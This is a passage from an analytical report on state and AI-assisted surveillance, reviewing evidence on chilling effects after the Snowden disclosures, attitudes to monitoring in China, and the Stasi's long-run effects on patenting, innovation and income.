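Outside China, *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) interviewed Ugandans who had protested against an oil pipeline. All of them assumed they were under extensive surveillance. One had changed phones three times after hearing strange noises on the line, and thought the government was learning of protesters' plans and disrupting them. They had protested anyway, but these interviews, like the memoirs of Polish dissidents, leave out people who stayed home out of fear.

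### How China differs from the historical cases

Open protest is far more common in China than it was in the GDR between 1953 and 1989. Freedom House counted 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent in 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024. Workers led more than half of those in the last quarter, and protests over unpaid wages reached a new peak. In October 2026 nine builders in the southern city of Shantou climbed onto the roof of a block of flats to demand their pay. AI monitoring evidently doesn't stop people with an urgent grievance and a local target from protesting. It may still stop them from joining with others, which would fit the instruction to grid managers to keep small matters from growing.

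The Chinese results on protest are also clearer than the Polish ones, which, after correction, show no reliable effect of additional officers on strikes. One possible reason is that facial recognition can identify strangers in a crowd without anyone noticing, which Polish officers could not do.

Steinert found fewer political prisoners in East German counties with more informers, whereas Xu found more in Chinese counties with more cameras. Steinert's theory can explain both results if the Chinese government, unlike East Germany's, arrests mainly confirmed opponents. The Stasi also had an alternative to prison that street cameras don't provide, because its informers could ruin a dissident's life from within his circle of friends.

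Surveillance in China is also much more open than the Stasi's was. Signs point out the cameras, patrols wear red armbands, and the World Values Survey puts China among the countries where people support government surveillance most. Just Tech reports an experiment in which support for more surveillance rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale after people read an official message about how cameras help to look after children and the elderly. Some of this support may be caution towards the interviewer, and some depends on what people know. In two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents, Chen and Zhan found that support fell when people learned that the state uses such systems to monitor everyone and to repress particular targets. It fell most for more intrusive measures, such as monitoring phone activity.

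## Whether people change what they say and read when they know they may be watched

Surveillance can frighten people only if they know or suspect it exists. East Germans knew that the Stasi had informers, but software can read messages on a company's servers for years without the senders noticing. The harm from AI monitoring therefore depends partly on what people find out about it.

Self-censorship depends entirely on whether people believe they are being monitored, so a false rumour of monitoring can silence them as well as actual monitoring can. Similarly, monitoring that nobody notices usually leaves trust intact. But people can still be punished without knowing they were watched. For example, a student may lose a university place over a private message and never learn why.

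Suppose a woman is curious about how dirty bombs work, and coming under suspicion would be 50 times as bad for her as satisfying her curiosity would be good. She will read an article about them as long as she thinks the chance of coming under suspicion is below 1 in 50. If the true chance is 1 in 20 but she believes it is 1 in 1,000, she reads the article. If a newspaper then reveals the surveillance programme and she raises her estimate to 1 in 20, she stops reading, although nobody is watching her more closely than before.

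### Wikipedia readers after June 2013

On 6 June 2013 newspapers began to report on PRISM and other NSA programmes that Snowden had disclosed. The news changed what people knew about surveillance that was already going on, which makes it a natural experiment on the effects of awareness. The experiment can't show the whole effect of surveillance, because people who already assumed the government was watching had no reason to change their habits.

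Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used the disclosures to test whether people had become more cautious about what they read. He took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the "terrorism" keywords on a list that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. They included "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism", and readers opened them 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney then estimated

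monthly views = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after the disclosures + β₃ × months since the disclosures + error,

where β₂ is the sudden change in June 2013 and β₃ is the change in the monthly trend. He ran the same calculation for other groups of articles that should not worry anybody. The percentages compare the sudden change with views in May 2013.

| Articles | Sudden change in views |
|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | More than −30% |
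| The same without the article on Hamas | −24% |
| 30 on terrorism that raise the most privacy concerns | −26% |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | −19% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as "bridge" | −2% (not significant) |
| 26 of the most popular articles | −7% (not significant) |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

Views of the whole encyclopedia also fell that month, so Penney subtracts 15 percentage points from the fall in views of the terrorism articles. This leaves a chilling effect of about 10 or 11 points.

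Comparison with articles on domestic security makes the size of the chilling effect less certain. Views of those articles fell by 19 percent, only seven points less than views of the most sensitive terrorism articles. Penney describes the 19 percent fall as statistically insignificant, but his appendix gives a p-value of 0.010. When he corrects for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last, the fall shrinks to 7 percent and is no longer significant, while views of the terrorism articles still fall by 25 percent. Measured against the domestic security articles, the chilling effect is seven points without the correction and 18 with it. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have exaggerated the fall in views of the terrorism articles, if it drew unusually many readers to them shortly before the disclosures.

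How long the effect lasted is even less clear. Views of the 30 most sensitive articles had been rising by about 26,000 a month. After June 2013 they fell by about 12,000 a month until the data end 14 months later. But in the full set of 48 articles, the change in trend is statistically significant only when Penney leaves out the article on Hamas, which people opened 1.2 million times during the Gaza war of July 2014, compared with about 72,000 times in a normal month. That spike is a good reason to leave the article out, but it also shows that people will read about a sensitive subject when they want to understand the news. Penney adds that many of these readers may have been new to Wikipedia and less worried about surveillance.

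The page counts do not record where readers lived, and nobody knows whether those who stayed away read the same things elsewhere.

Penney found no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia, so fear of prosecution is unlikely to explain the fall. He asked 415 internet users to rate the 48 topics from 1 to 5. They thought reading about the topics was unlikely to get anyone into trouble with the government (1.95 on average), but were somewhat more inclined to avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring people online (2.62). Penney suggests that people feared being labelled as deviant or having their reading exposed. On the context view, surveillance without punishment should do little harm in a country with working courts. A fall of around 10 percent in lawful reading is weak evidence against that view.

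Americans learned from the disclosures that a government agency could see much of what they did online, yet most of those who had been reading about terrorism continued to. If greater reach alone caused severe self-censorship, as the reach view implies, the fall in reading should have been larger.

### Search terms and privacy tools

Alex Marthews, a privacy activist, and Catherine Tucker, a professor of management at MIT, had already found a smaller effect on Google searches. They used Google Trends, which tracks the popularity of search terms over time, to compare terms from the same government list with popular searches. Independent raters judged how sensitive each listed term was. According to Penney, searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent after June 2013. In a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker wrote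 that there were many reasons to expect no effect, including that the revelations might interest few people.

The statistics blog StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) reported a "small but definite change" in searches in the United States but none in other countries. It called press reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. The finding for other countries is less secure than the one for the United States, because Marthews and Tucker described a longer-run effect on users abroad as well in a later version of their paper, which Penney quotes. Some people may also have moved their sensitive searches to another search engine instead of giving them up. DuckDuckGo, which advertises its privacy, attributed a rise in its traffic to the news about PRISM.

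Surveys also suggest that people change their behavior when they know they may be watched. In a 2015 poll by the Pew Research Center, 87 percent of American adults knew of the Snowden stories, and about a third of those said they had changed their internet or phone habits, according to an article republished by Strategic Study India (2016). Thirteen percent said they had avoided certain terms online, and 14 percent said they were talking face to face more often instead of by phone. People may remember being more careful than they were, but the web data suggest that at least some did change what they read.

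*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* reaches a more sceptical conclusion using daily data on American web users between May 2013 and January 2014. In the week after the first Snowden reports, the share of users of Microsoft's search engine Bing who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4 percent and then fell to as much as 13 percent below their starting level. Tor, a program that hides a user's location and browsing, gained at most 15,000 American users in the first six weeks. The birth of Prince George that July attracted far more searches than the surveillance did, even though newspapers kept covering the NSA.

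These results are compatible with the immediate fall in reading, since a slightly nervous person might skip an article, which takes no effort, but not learn to use Tor. However, they make a lasting fall harder to believe. If most people had lost interest in surveillance within weeks, something else may have caused part of the decline that Penney observed over the following year.

The NSA's programmes also gave individuals little reason to think that anyone was interested in them personally. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, note that a driver may panic at the sight of a police car by the roadside but hardly think about online surveillance that covers everyone. They add that even the Stasi kept files on only a little more than a third of East Germans, so having a file singled a person out. AI software could read everyone's posts and also send a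 warning to each person it flags. The studies of 2013 don't show how people would react to such warnings.

The Snowden disclosures may have reduced trust in institutions more than they changed behaviour. According to *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, the share of German internet users who distrusted the way governments and companies handled data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority said they had changed how they managed their data. The disclosures may explain only part of that rise, because it was measured over two years. Facebook also reported that trust had fallen but that people used it as often as before.

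### Whether the watcher is a person or an algorithm

Speaking is riskier than reading because other people can see it. In Xu's experiment, server monitoring made Chinese students less willing to complain, but the only human watchers were secret informers, so it did not test people who watched openly. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared people and algorithms that watched openly and found that participants objected more to the algorithm.

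In one experiment, 157 American students met in small groups on Zoom and thought up themes for an amusement park. Some believed a research assistant was monitoring and evaluating them, and others believed an AI was. After three minutes, every group received a message saying it wasn't producing enough ideas. Some groups received it from an "AI Technology Feed", which was actually a Zoom account the researchers had created. Each student then had five minutes to invent attractions alone.

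When Schlund and Zitek later invited comments on the study, 31 percent of the students in the AI groups criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 percent in the human groups. The AI groups also came up with fewer attractions, 6.1 per student compared with 8.4. A second version, with 117 participants, made the two conditions more alike by having both the AI and the human watcher stay in the meeting throughout and send their messages in writing. The gaps were smaller but remained. About 12 percent of participants criticised the AI and none criticised the human, and those watched by the AI produced 6.2 ideas each, compared with 7.7 for those watched by the human.

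Schlund and Zitek's explanation is that people expect an algorithm to take their behaviour out of context, so they feel they must act in particular ways to avoid being misunderstood. People also tend to overestimate how well another human understands their intentions. One student whose exams were monitored by software said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025), a study of online crowdworkers, also argues that this loss of context shapes whether people comply or resist.

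The experiments support this explanation only in part. In the second version, participants who believed an AI was watching felt less free to act as they chose. This seemed to explain their complaints, but it did not explain why they came up with fewer ideas. Neither version had an unwatched group, so the experiments can't show how much either kind of monitoring reduced the number of ideas. Politeness may explain some of the difference in complaints, since criticising a research assistant is more awkward than criticising a program.

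The students' complaints also show that monitoring doesn't always keep people quiet, though these students had little to lose by criticising it. A Chinese student who complains about her university's server monitoring on that university's network has much more to lose.

In another experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either a person or an algorithm analysed some of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, people felt 0.36 points less free under the algorithm than under a person, on a seven-point scale. When the purpose was only to give them helpful feedback, the difference was not significant. People felt 0.69 points freer when the algorithm gave feedback than when it evaluated them, nearly twice the difference between being evaluated by a person and by the algorithm.

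The purpose of monitoring therefore seems to matter more than who does it, at least when people imagine being monitored at work. States usually monitor people to evaluate them, so these results suggest that people who know about AI monitoring may feel more constrained by it than by an official openly watching them. The reaction could weaken as people get used to language models, which handle context much better than the software of 2021 and 2022, when Schlund and Zitek registered most of these experiments. It could also strengthen as people learn how many false alarms such systems produce.

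### Which kinds of monitoring Chinese citizens support

Chen and Zhan found that support for surveillance in China also depends on what people know about its purpose. In spring 2023 they surveyed 2,133 internet users, most of them young, from two online panels. All of them read that cameras help to catch criminals and that health codes, the phone apps China used during the pandemic, helped to trace infections. Some also read that the state uses cameras and phones to collect and analyse citizens' daily activities. Others read about repression, with examples from Chinese state media. Officials had used health codes to stop people from withdrawing money from their own bank accounts, and had used cameras to monitor property owners who were defending their rights together. A fourth group read about both mass monitoring and repression.

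Everyone then rated four measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The last three columns show how much lower support was than among people who had read only about the benefits.

| Measure | Average support | After reading about mass monitoring | After reading about repression | After reading about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.12 |
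| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phone locations | 2.7 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Analysing phone use | 2.2 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.22 |

Support depended much more on the kind of monitoring than on the information. Average support for analysing phone use, which includes messages, social media posts and searches, was more than a point lower than support for street cameras, and below the midpoint of 2.5. Evidence that Chinese people accept cameras is therefore a poor guide to whether they accept software that reads their messages. People concerned about their personal safety were more favourable to cameras but less favourable to the analysis of phone use.

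The information about repression had a somewhat larger effect than the information about mass monitoring. Chen and Zhan suggest that people were already used to the idea that the state collects data on everyone, but knew less about how it could use the data against particular people. Earlier research they cite also found that Chinese citizens approve of surveillance systems significantly less when they learn that the systems can be used to punish.

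The survey measured opinions about policy, and people can oppose a measure without changing what they write to their friends. About half of those who started the survey did not finish it. That is normal for online surveys, but nervous people may have been more likely to stop, and some who finished may have hidden their objections.

### What courts and legal limits change

American courts have been reluctant to treat self-censorship as an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the army's collection of data on civilians because a "subjective chill" was no substitute for a specific harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, decided four months before Snowden's disclosures, five justices dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance. They found the plaintiffs' claim that the NSA would intercept their communications too speculative, and called the costs of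 avoiding surveillance self-inflicted. In October 2015, a judge dismissed a suit by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, because the foundation lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Penney hoped his page counts would help such plaintiffs show a real injury.

Secrecy makes it harder to prove in court that surveillance caused harm. Penney cites the law professor Neil Richards, who calls it a "brutal paradox" that people must prove they were harmed by surveillance when only the government knows whom it watched. Monitoring that nobody notices has no chilling effect, but nobody can challenge it in court either. Disclosing it frightens some people and gives others the evidence they need to sue.

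Legal scholars disagree about whether the law can keep up with technology. Orin Kerr argues that when a new tool greatly expands police power, courts strengthen constitutional protection to restore the earlier balance. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that restoring that balance is impossible under current American rules, because even the strongest privacy laws let governments and companies watch people more than before. If that is right, monitoring can keep growing without breaking any rules.

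Rules about access can affect what the police do even without independent courts. Police officers in a southern Chinese city told Chen and Zhan that they needed authorisation from a provincial command centre to see WeChat data, but only needed permission from city authorities to get phone locations. They had come to prefer phone locations, partly because they were so easy to get. Such a rule limits how often officers look at messages, but it gives citizens no way to object, and they may not know it exists.

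None of the studies described here measures how much courts or legal limits reduce self-censorship. Readers avoided sensitive articles in 2013 although the United States had independent courts, so courts don't prevent the effect entirely, though they may have kept it small. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who learned of similar surveillance under stronger and weaker legal protection, or follow the same people before and after a court restricted a programme. They can't use Penney's data for this because the data don't show which country a reader was in.

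The experiments and web data all predate the AI screening of foreigners' social media that three unions have alleged in the United States. A citizen who read about dirty bombs in 2013 had little reason to expect punishment, but a foreign student whose post offends the government may lose her visa. Self-censorship among such students could therefore be much greater than the 5 or 10 percent found in 2013. Researchers could estimate how many stop posting to escape the screening by comparing how often foreign and American students at the same universities posted about politics before and after March 2025, when the government began its campaign to cancel visas. They would need to count deleted posts as well as new ones, and to find students willing to let researchers read their accounts.

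## Whether surveillance reduces innovation or feeds it

Someone who skips an encyclopedia article because the government may notice might also drop an unusual research idea or avoid discussing it with strangers. If many people did this, a watched society would invent less. But surveillance also produces data, which companies need to build AI, so a state that watches everyone might speed up AI development while slowing other kinds of invention.

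Most research on this question measures innovation by patents, because patent offices record when and where inventors worked. Patents are an imperfect measure, since some companies keep inventions secret, others file several patents on much the same idea to block rivals, and a patent doesn't show that anybody used the invention.

### Patents in heavily watched counties

The most direct estimate comes from the 2015 version of the Stasi study. Lichter and colleagues compared patents per 100,000 inhabitants in 186 East German counties in 1928, 1929, 1993 and every year from 1995 to 2005. They estimated

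patents = county effect + year effect + βₜ × informer density + controls + error.

The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, such as a long engineering tradition. Each county has only one figure for informer density, so the method estimates a separate coefficient, βₜ, for each year t. This coefficient measures how much the patent gap between heavily and lightly watched counties had changed since 1929. For example, if a heavily watched county had two more patents than a lightly watched one in 1929 and two fewer in 2005, it had lost four patents relative to that county.

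The table converts some of the estimates into the effect of one SD more informers.

| Year | Effect on patents per 100,000 people | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.6 |
| 1997 | −0.1 | −1.6 to +1.3 |
| 1998 | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.6 |
| 2000 | −1.4 | −3.0 to +0.2 |
| 2003 | −2.3 | −4.7 to 0.0 |
| 2004 | −1.4 | −3.6 to +0.8 |
| 2005 | −2.4 | −4.6 to −0.2 |

In the first years after reunification, informers made no difference to patenting. Lichter and colleagues date the start of the decline in patenting to 1997, though their estimate for that year is still practically zero. By 2005, a county with one standard deviation more informers had 2.4 fewer patents per 100,000 people, a gap of about 20 percent.

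This is weak evidence. Of the twelve estimates for the years after reunification, only the one for 2005 passes the usual significance test, though those for 2000 and 2003 come close. The gap also shrinks by 40 percent between 2003 and 2004 and then widens again. Events in the 1980s can't easily explain that. Chance is a more likely cause, because patenting rates vary widely. The average is 12 patents per 100,000 people, but the highest for any county in any year is 213.

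The pre-war data are thin too, covering only 1928 and 1929, so the only available check for an earlier trend is the change between those two years. Heavily watched counties lost ground by 0.6 patents per SD, though this could be chance. If measured from 1928 instead of 1929, the gap would be 3.0 patents in 2005 and already almost 0.7 in 1993.

The preferred model has a less obvious weakness. It lets each GDR district follow its own path after 1990, so it mainly compares counties within the same district. This removes differences between regional economies, but also the differences between zealous and relaxed district chiefs that make the border design and the instrument convincing. The Stasi may have watched one county more than another in the same district for reasons that could also have affected later patenting, such as a factory with an important laboratory. Lichter and colleagues control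 for industrial employment, strategic industries and the 1953 uprising, which should cover some of these reasons. In the simplest version, without controls, the gap is significant in 1998, 1999, 2000 and 2003 but not in 2005.

If the effect is real, emigration may explain it, as Lichter and colleagues suggest. The gap opened just as a second wave of young, educated East Germans began to leave for the West. Their estimates for 2005 imply that one SD more informers reduced a county's population by about 1.6 percent. For so small a loss to reduce patents per head by 20 percent, the people who left must have been about 13 times as inventive as the average resident, which is possible because most people never patent anything. Controlling for a county's current population hardly changes the result, but this control doesn't capture whether the people who left were engineers.

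Later versions of the study give the patent finding less prominence or none. The introduction to Lichter and colleagues' 2016 version lists lower self-employment, higher unemployment and emigration among the economic effects, but not patents. That version still used the panel method, so the later change of method doesn't explain the omission. The 2019 version doesn't report patents among its main results. The abstract of the 2021 journal version, which the research institute IZA calls a "substantially revised version" of the 2015 paper, lists only income, unemployment and self-employment as economic outcomes. The patent result may have been dropped for lack of space or because it was fragile. Either way, the estimate gives reason to look for an effect on innovation but doesn't reliably measure its size.

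### The gap between East and West

Comparisons between formerly communist and western regions show much larger differences in patenting, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of surveillance. *The long-lasting impact of historical shocks on innovation activity* (Fritsch, Greve and Wyrwich, 2025) compares patents in East and West Germany. After reunification, patenting increased in both parts of the country until recently, but it grew faster in the West, so the gap widened considerably. The East fell behind most in technologies in which both parts had specialised before 1990.

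East Germans had by then lived under West German laws and institutions for years, so good formal institutions were evidently not enough to close the gap. But the comparison measures the combined effect of all the differences between the two countries and of how they reunited, including the Stasi, 40 years of central planning, the closure or restructuring of most East German employers in the early 1990s, and the loss of many skilled workers.

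In a second paper, Fritsch, Greve and Wyrwich (2025) compared 58 regions in formerly communist parts of the European Union, including East Germany, with 147 western regions to study how communism still affects patenting. The formerly communist regions had 0.65 patents per 10,000 inhabitants, and the western regions had 2.89. Residents of the formerly communist regions also trusted other people less (4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.3) and rated their public services as more corrupt, less impartial and of lower quality.

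The method, mediation analysis, splits the effect of communism on patents into separate routes. To estimate the route through trust, it multiplies the effect of communism on trust by the effect of trust on patents. It does the same for the quality of government and treats the remainder as a direct effect.

| Route from communism to patents | Calculation | Effect | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
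| Quality of government | −0.537 × 0.414 | −0.222 | 54% |
| Trust between people | −0.470 × 0.150 | −0.070 | 17% |
| Neither | | −0.117 | 29% |

Institutions and trust therefore account for about 70 percent of the legacy, with institutions making up most of that share. The results are similar for patents with more than one inventor, though trust contributes slightly more (21 percent).

The split between trust and the quality of government is uncertain. When Fritsch and colleagues left the quality of government out of the model, the share that runs through trust rose from 17 to 51 percent, because regions with honest officials also tend to have trusting residents. The combined figure of 70 percent is also uncertain, because the surveys of trust and government date from 2018 to 2021 and the patents from 2016 to 2020. Prosperous, inventive regions may have better governments because they can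 afford them, rather than being inventive because they are well governed. Fritsch and colleagues argue that trust and institutions didn't determine which countries became communist, but something else, such as wealth, could still raise trust, the quality of government and patenting together.

This analysis does not measure surveillance. Secret police may have contributed to the loss of trust, but so may shortages, corruption and the turmoil of the 1990s. The result does suggest that a government can harm innovation more through bad courts and officials than by making people suspicious of one another. If so, the betrayal view, which holds that software does little damage because it leaves trust intact, would omit the more important way governments harm innovation. A state that uses AI monitoring to protect corrupt officials from criticism could discourage inventors even without informers.

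A study of company founders bears more directly on surveillance. Research partners have to show each other their ideas before anyone knows whether a project will succeed, and no contract can rule out every way of cheating. East German entrepreneurs who grew up in heavily watched regions cooperated less with others on research, according to Fritsch and colleagues' summary of the 2022 study, which Wyrwich co-wrote. *How authoritarian regimes hurt R&D cooperation*, Wyrwich, Noseleit and colleagues' own summary, suggests that such founders may overlook some of the options a market economy gives them. Less cooperation is what we would expect if informers had taught people to keep their ideas to themselves, but the study shows only an association.

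### What became of East Germany's inventors

By 1990, a larger share of the workforce worked in research and development in the GDR than in West Germany. In *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, Hünermund and Hipp (2025) searched the records of reunified Germany up to 2000 for 25,218 East Germans who had patented something in 1989 or 1990. They matched people by name, field and the date of their first patent in reunified Germany.

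Only 6.7 percent, about 1,700 people, patented again. Some of the others may be missing because they changed their name or field, but most careers in invention probably did end. East German output fell by 30 percent in two years, and fewer than 30 percent of the staff of public research institutes stayed in continuous employment. Losses this large would make the effect of a few more informers per thousand people hard to detect in the early 1990s, even if it existed. This may be another reason the county estimates show no effect at first.

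Inventors from places with strong support for the ruling party were less likely to continue. Hünermund and Hipp measured this support by the vote for the party's successor in the free election of March 1990. Because local economic troubles could affect both votes and careers, they used reception of West German television as an instrument for party support. Earlier research had found that western programmes made East Germans more content with their regime, apparently by entertaining them. Hills and distance kept the signal from reaching the areas around Dresden and Greifswald.

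The instrument isn't ideal, because Dresden was one of the cities where East German patenting became concentrated after 1990, so its inventors may have had better prospects for reasons unrelated to television. The study also isolates the effect of local political attitudes, not that of informers.

Surveillance does play a part in Hünermund and Hipp's explanation. They argue that fear of the Stasi led people to rely on family and close friends, groups the Stasi found harder to infiltrate, and to keep their distance from everyone else. But new ideas often come from acquaintances in other circles, so inventors in such communities had few people to learn from. The 2016 version of the Stasi study supports only part of this argument. Lichter and colleagues found that people from heavily watched counties volunteered less in clubs and associations, as the argument predicts, but also had fewer close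 friends.

Twenty-seven percent of the inventors who kept patenting did so from an address in West Germany, many of them in or near cities such as Munich and Stuttgart. Those from strongly socialist communities were more likely to move there. Some of the patents that a heavily watched county lost may therefore have been filed in Bavaria instead. Germany as a whole lost less than the county did, but comparing counties doesn't separate the two losses. In a country whose inventors can't leave, the same pressures would perhaps waste more talent.

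### Technology theft

The Stasi also helped East German industry by stealing knowledge abroad rather than by watching citizens at home. Its informants in West German companies supplied documents and sometimes whole devices, mainly in energy, chemistry, electronics and machine building. East German researchers then took the technology apart and copied it.

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), Glitz and Meyersson analysed everything these informants delivered between 1970 and 1989. The productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed significantly in industries that received more information. According to Hünermund and Hipp, the version published in 2020 estimates that the theft raised East German productivity by 9.5 percent.

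The GDR might have spied most in industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson used the sudden loss of productive informants. When a source in a West German electronics company fell ill, retired or lost his job, his secrets stopped arriving for reasons unrelated to the prospects of East German electronics. Hünermund and Hipp applied the same approach to individual careers and found that inventors in fields with more stolen knowledge were more likely to keep patenting after 1990.

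This evidence doesn't show that monitoring a population helps it innovate. The Stasi had informants both in Western companies such as Siemens and in domestic groups such as a Leipzig choir, but only the company informants supplied information that engineers could use. Stealing technology also depends on someone else doing the original research.

The county estimates could still mix the effects of surveillance with those of technology theft. The Stasi kept offices inside some large state companies, some of which collected suggestions from senior staff about which Western technologies to steal. If counties with these offices had both more informers and more stolen technology, the benefits of theft would hide part of any harm from surveillance. Lichter and colleagues control for the seven largest of these offices, which should reduce the problem.

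### Data for AI companies

Domestic surveillance may now help a country develop AI, a benefit the Stasi's card indexes never offered. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that authoritarian institutions usually harm innovation but may help research in deep learning, a branch of AI in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data. A government with few privacy laws can collect images and records on a scale that democracies don't allow. Citing Beraja and colleagues, they add that it can then share these data with domestic companies as a kind of subsidy. The companies can use the data to build better software, which improves surveillance and so produces more data.

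Beraja and colleagues found that facial-recognition companies released more software after winning police contracts in places with political unrest. This is the best evidence that surveillance feeds innovation, though part of the gain may have come from the contract money rather than the police data.

The benefit probably doesn't extend to AI in general, because a surveillance state's secrecy can also keep data from its researchers. Karpa and colleagues cite research that found Chinese security services willingly share data with companies that build surveillance tools. But in self-driving cars, speech recognition and robotics, Chinese researchers often had less or worse data than their American and European colleagues. Local officials gained nothing by sharing such data and feared getting into trouble for it.

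Karpa and colleagues also describe two ways control reduces innovation. First, censorship makes information more expensive. In 2013, Peking University reportedly charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the Chinese internet and $14.50 for the whole internet. Second, censorship hides information. The versions of academic journals available in China omit some foreign articles critical of the government, so researchers there may never learn that those articles exist.

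Surveillance can make people less creative. Karpa and colleagues use a comparison from psychology, in which a creative task is like a maze with one entrance and many exits. People who expect a reward or an evaluation hurry to the nearest exit, while people who enjoy the maze explore it and sometimes find a better way out. Monitoring may therefore increase routine research while reducing the chance of a breakthrough.

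Psychological evidence suggests that the purpose of surveillance matters more than its presence. In experiments by Enzle and Anderson (1993), summarised by Karpa and colleagues, people enjoyed a task less for its own sake when somebody watched to evaluate them or enforce rules. Their enjoyment fell even further when nobody stated a purpose but they suspected one of these motives. It rose when they believed that the watcher wanted to help. Similarly, a more recent study found that call-centre work feels freer when an algorithm gives feedback than when it judges. AI monitoring by a state will often resemble the worst of these cases, because people know that software may be reading their messages but not what it is looking for. However, a laboratory task lasts minutes, and a scientist who has spent ten years on a problem may be harder to discourage.

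Karpa and colleagues don't estimate which effect is larger, but they propose that it depends on what AI research needs most. A surveillance state has an advantage if progress comes mainly from feeding more data into known methods, while a freer country does if progress requires new ideas. Since they wrote this in 2021, language models have become central to AI. These models learn largely from text and code, much of it public, so footage from street cameras is of little use for training them. An archive of everyone's private messages might be more useful, although much of it would be repetitive.

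### Whether gains in AI can offset losses elsewhere

A rough calculation shows how large the gains would have to be. Suppose that AI companies produce a share x of a country's innovation, that surveillance raises their output by a fraction G and that it lowers everyone else's by a fraction L. The country breaks even when G × x = L × (1 − x), which gives

x = L / (L + G).

Beraja and colleagues' estimate for companies with police contracts in places prone to unrest implies that G is 49 percent. The 2015 Stasi study suggests that L is 20 percent, but that figure is very uncertain, so the table also shows smaller losses. About 14 percent of the facial-recognition companies in the Chinese study won a security contract, so the last column assumes that 14 percent of the AI industry gains and the rest is unaffected.

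| Loss outside AI | Share of innovation AI must supply if all AI companies gain | Share if only 14% of the industry gains |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 74% |
| 10% | 17% | 59% |
| 5% | 9% | 42% |

If only companies with police contracts benefit, AI would have to account for between two fifths and three quarters of a country's innovation for the gains to offset the losses. These figures are only illustrative, because the calculation treats a software release and a patent as equally valuable and combines an effect from China with one from East Germany. Contract winners may also be larger than other companies, which would make the last column too pessimistic. But the calculation also counts better surveillance software as a gain, and the people under surveillance may not consider it one.

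It also assumes that a country can get the data only by watching its citizens. Governments hold weather records, maps, traffic counts and medical images that researchers could use with much less intrusion. Some of the benefit that Karpa and colleagues attribute to surveillance therefore comes from sharing government data, which a democracy could also do.

### When AI does the research

Nobody has measured how surveillance affects innovation when AI does part of the inventing, so this paragraph is reasoning rather than a finding. The mechanisms described so far all work through people: founders avoid partners they don't trust, scientists choose safe questions and engineers emigrate. AI systems can now carry out some research themselves, and they don't distrust each other, worry about their careers or emigrate. This could weaken the link between free inquiry and invention.

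If a country invents most things that way, its government could frighten its scientists and lose less technology than the GDR did. This would remove one of the few selfish reasons a dictator has for leaving researchers alone. A regime that needs physicists and can't replace them may tolerate some of their opinions.

The link would probably not disappear, though. People still decide which problems are worth solving and whether to act on an unwelcome answer. An AI system can search through possible drugs, but it can't detect that a vaccine is failing if hospitals hide the cases, or that a bridge design is unsafe if engineers are afraid to report the cracks. Surveillance would harm invention least in fields such as mathematics, where software can check the result, and more in medicine, public health and the social sciences, which depend on honest reports from people who may have reasons to keep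 quiet.

Censoring an AI model, by removing facts from its training data or training it to avoid certain subjects, may also make it less useful for research involving those facts or subjects. If every laboratory used the same restricted model, all of them would have the same blind spots, whereas human scientists differ in what they have read and how much they dare to say.

Researchers who work with AI may also become easier to watch. A chemist used to try out a foolish idea in her head, in a notebook or over lunch with a colleague. If she now tries it out on an AI assistant, she leaves a record of every false start, which her employer or the state may be able to read. She may stop asking foolish questions if she thinks they can see them, and would then miss some of the inventions that AI could have helped her make.

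## How much long-run income surveillance cost

Any effect of surveillance on income would reach far more people than its effect on invention, because most people have to earn a living and few ever file a patent. In the economic half of their Stasi study, Lichter and colleagues followed East Germans in the household panel until 2010 and compared their earnings, unemployment and self-employment, using the same border pairs and instrument as for trust.

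### Pay, jobs and schooling

People from counties with one standard deviation more informers earned about 5.4 percent less (0.056 log points), or 84 euros a month among those with a job. The loss rises to 108 euros if people who wanted work but had none are counted as earning nothing. They also spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, about five days a year. *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, a press release from ZEW, where Siegloch worked, gives five days a month, apparently by mistake.

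| Outcome | Effect of one SD more informers | p-value (few districts) | p-value (shuffling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | −0.056 log points | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| Time unemployed | +1.4 percentage points | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| Chance of self-employment | −1.6 percentage points | 0.141 | 0.103 |

All three results pass the standard tests, but only income passes either of the stricter ones. But the income estimate falls to −0.044 and is no longer statistically significant when Lichter and colleagues pair each county with all its neighbours across the district border instead of just one.

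The income result is more consistent in sign than the trust result, which changed sign during the analysis. The raw income figure across all counties is −0.041, and the estimate stays negative at every later step.

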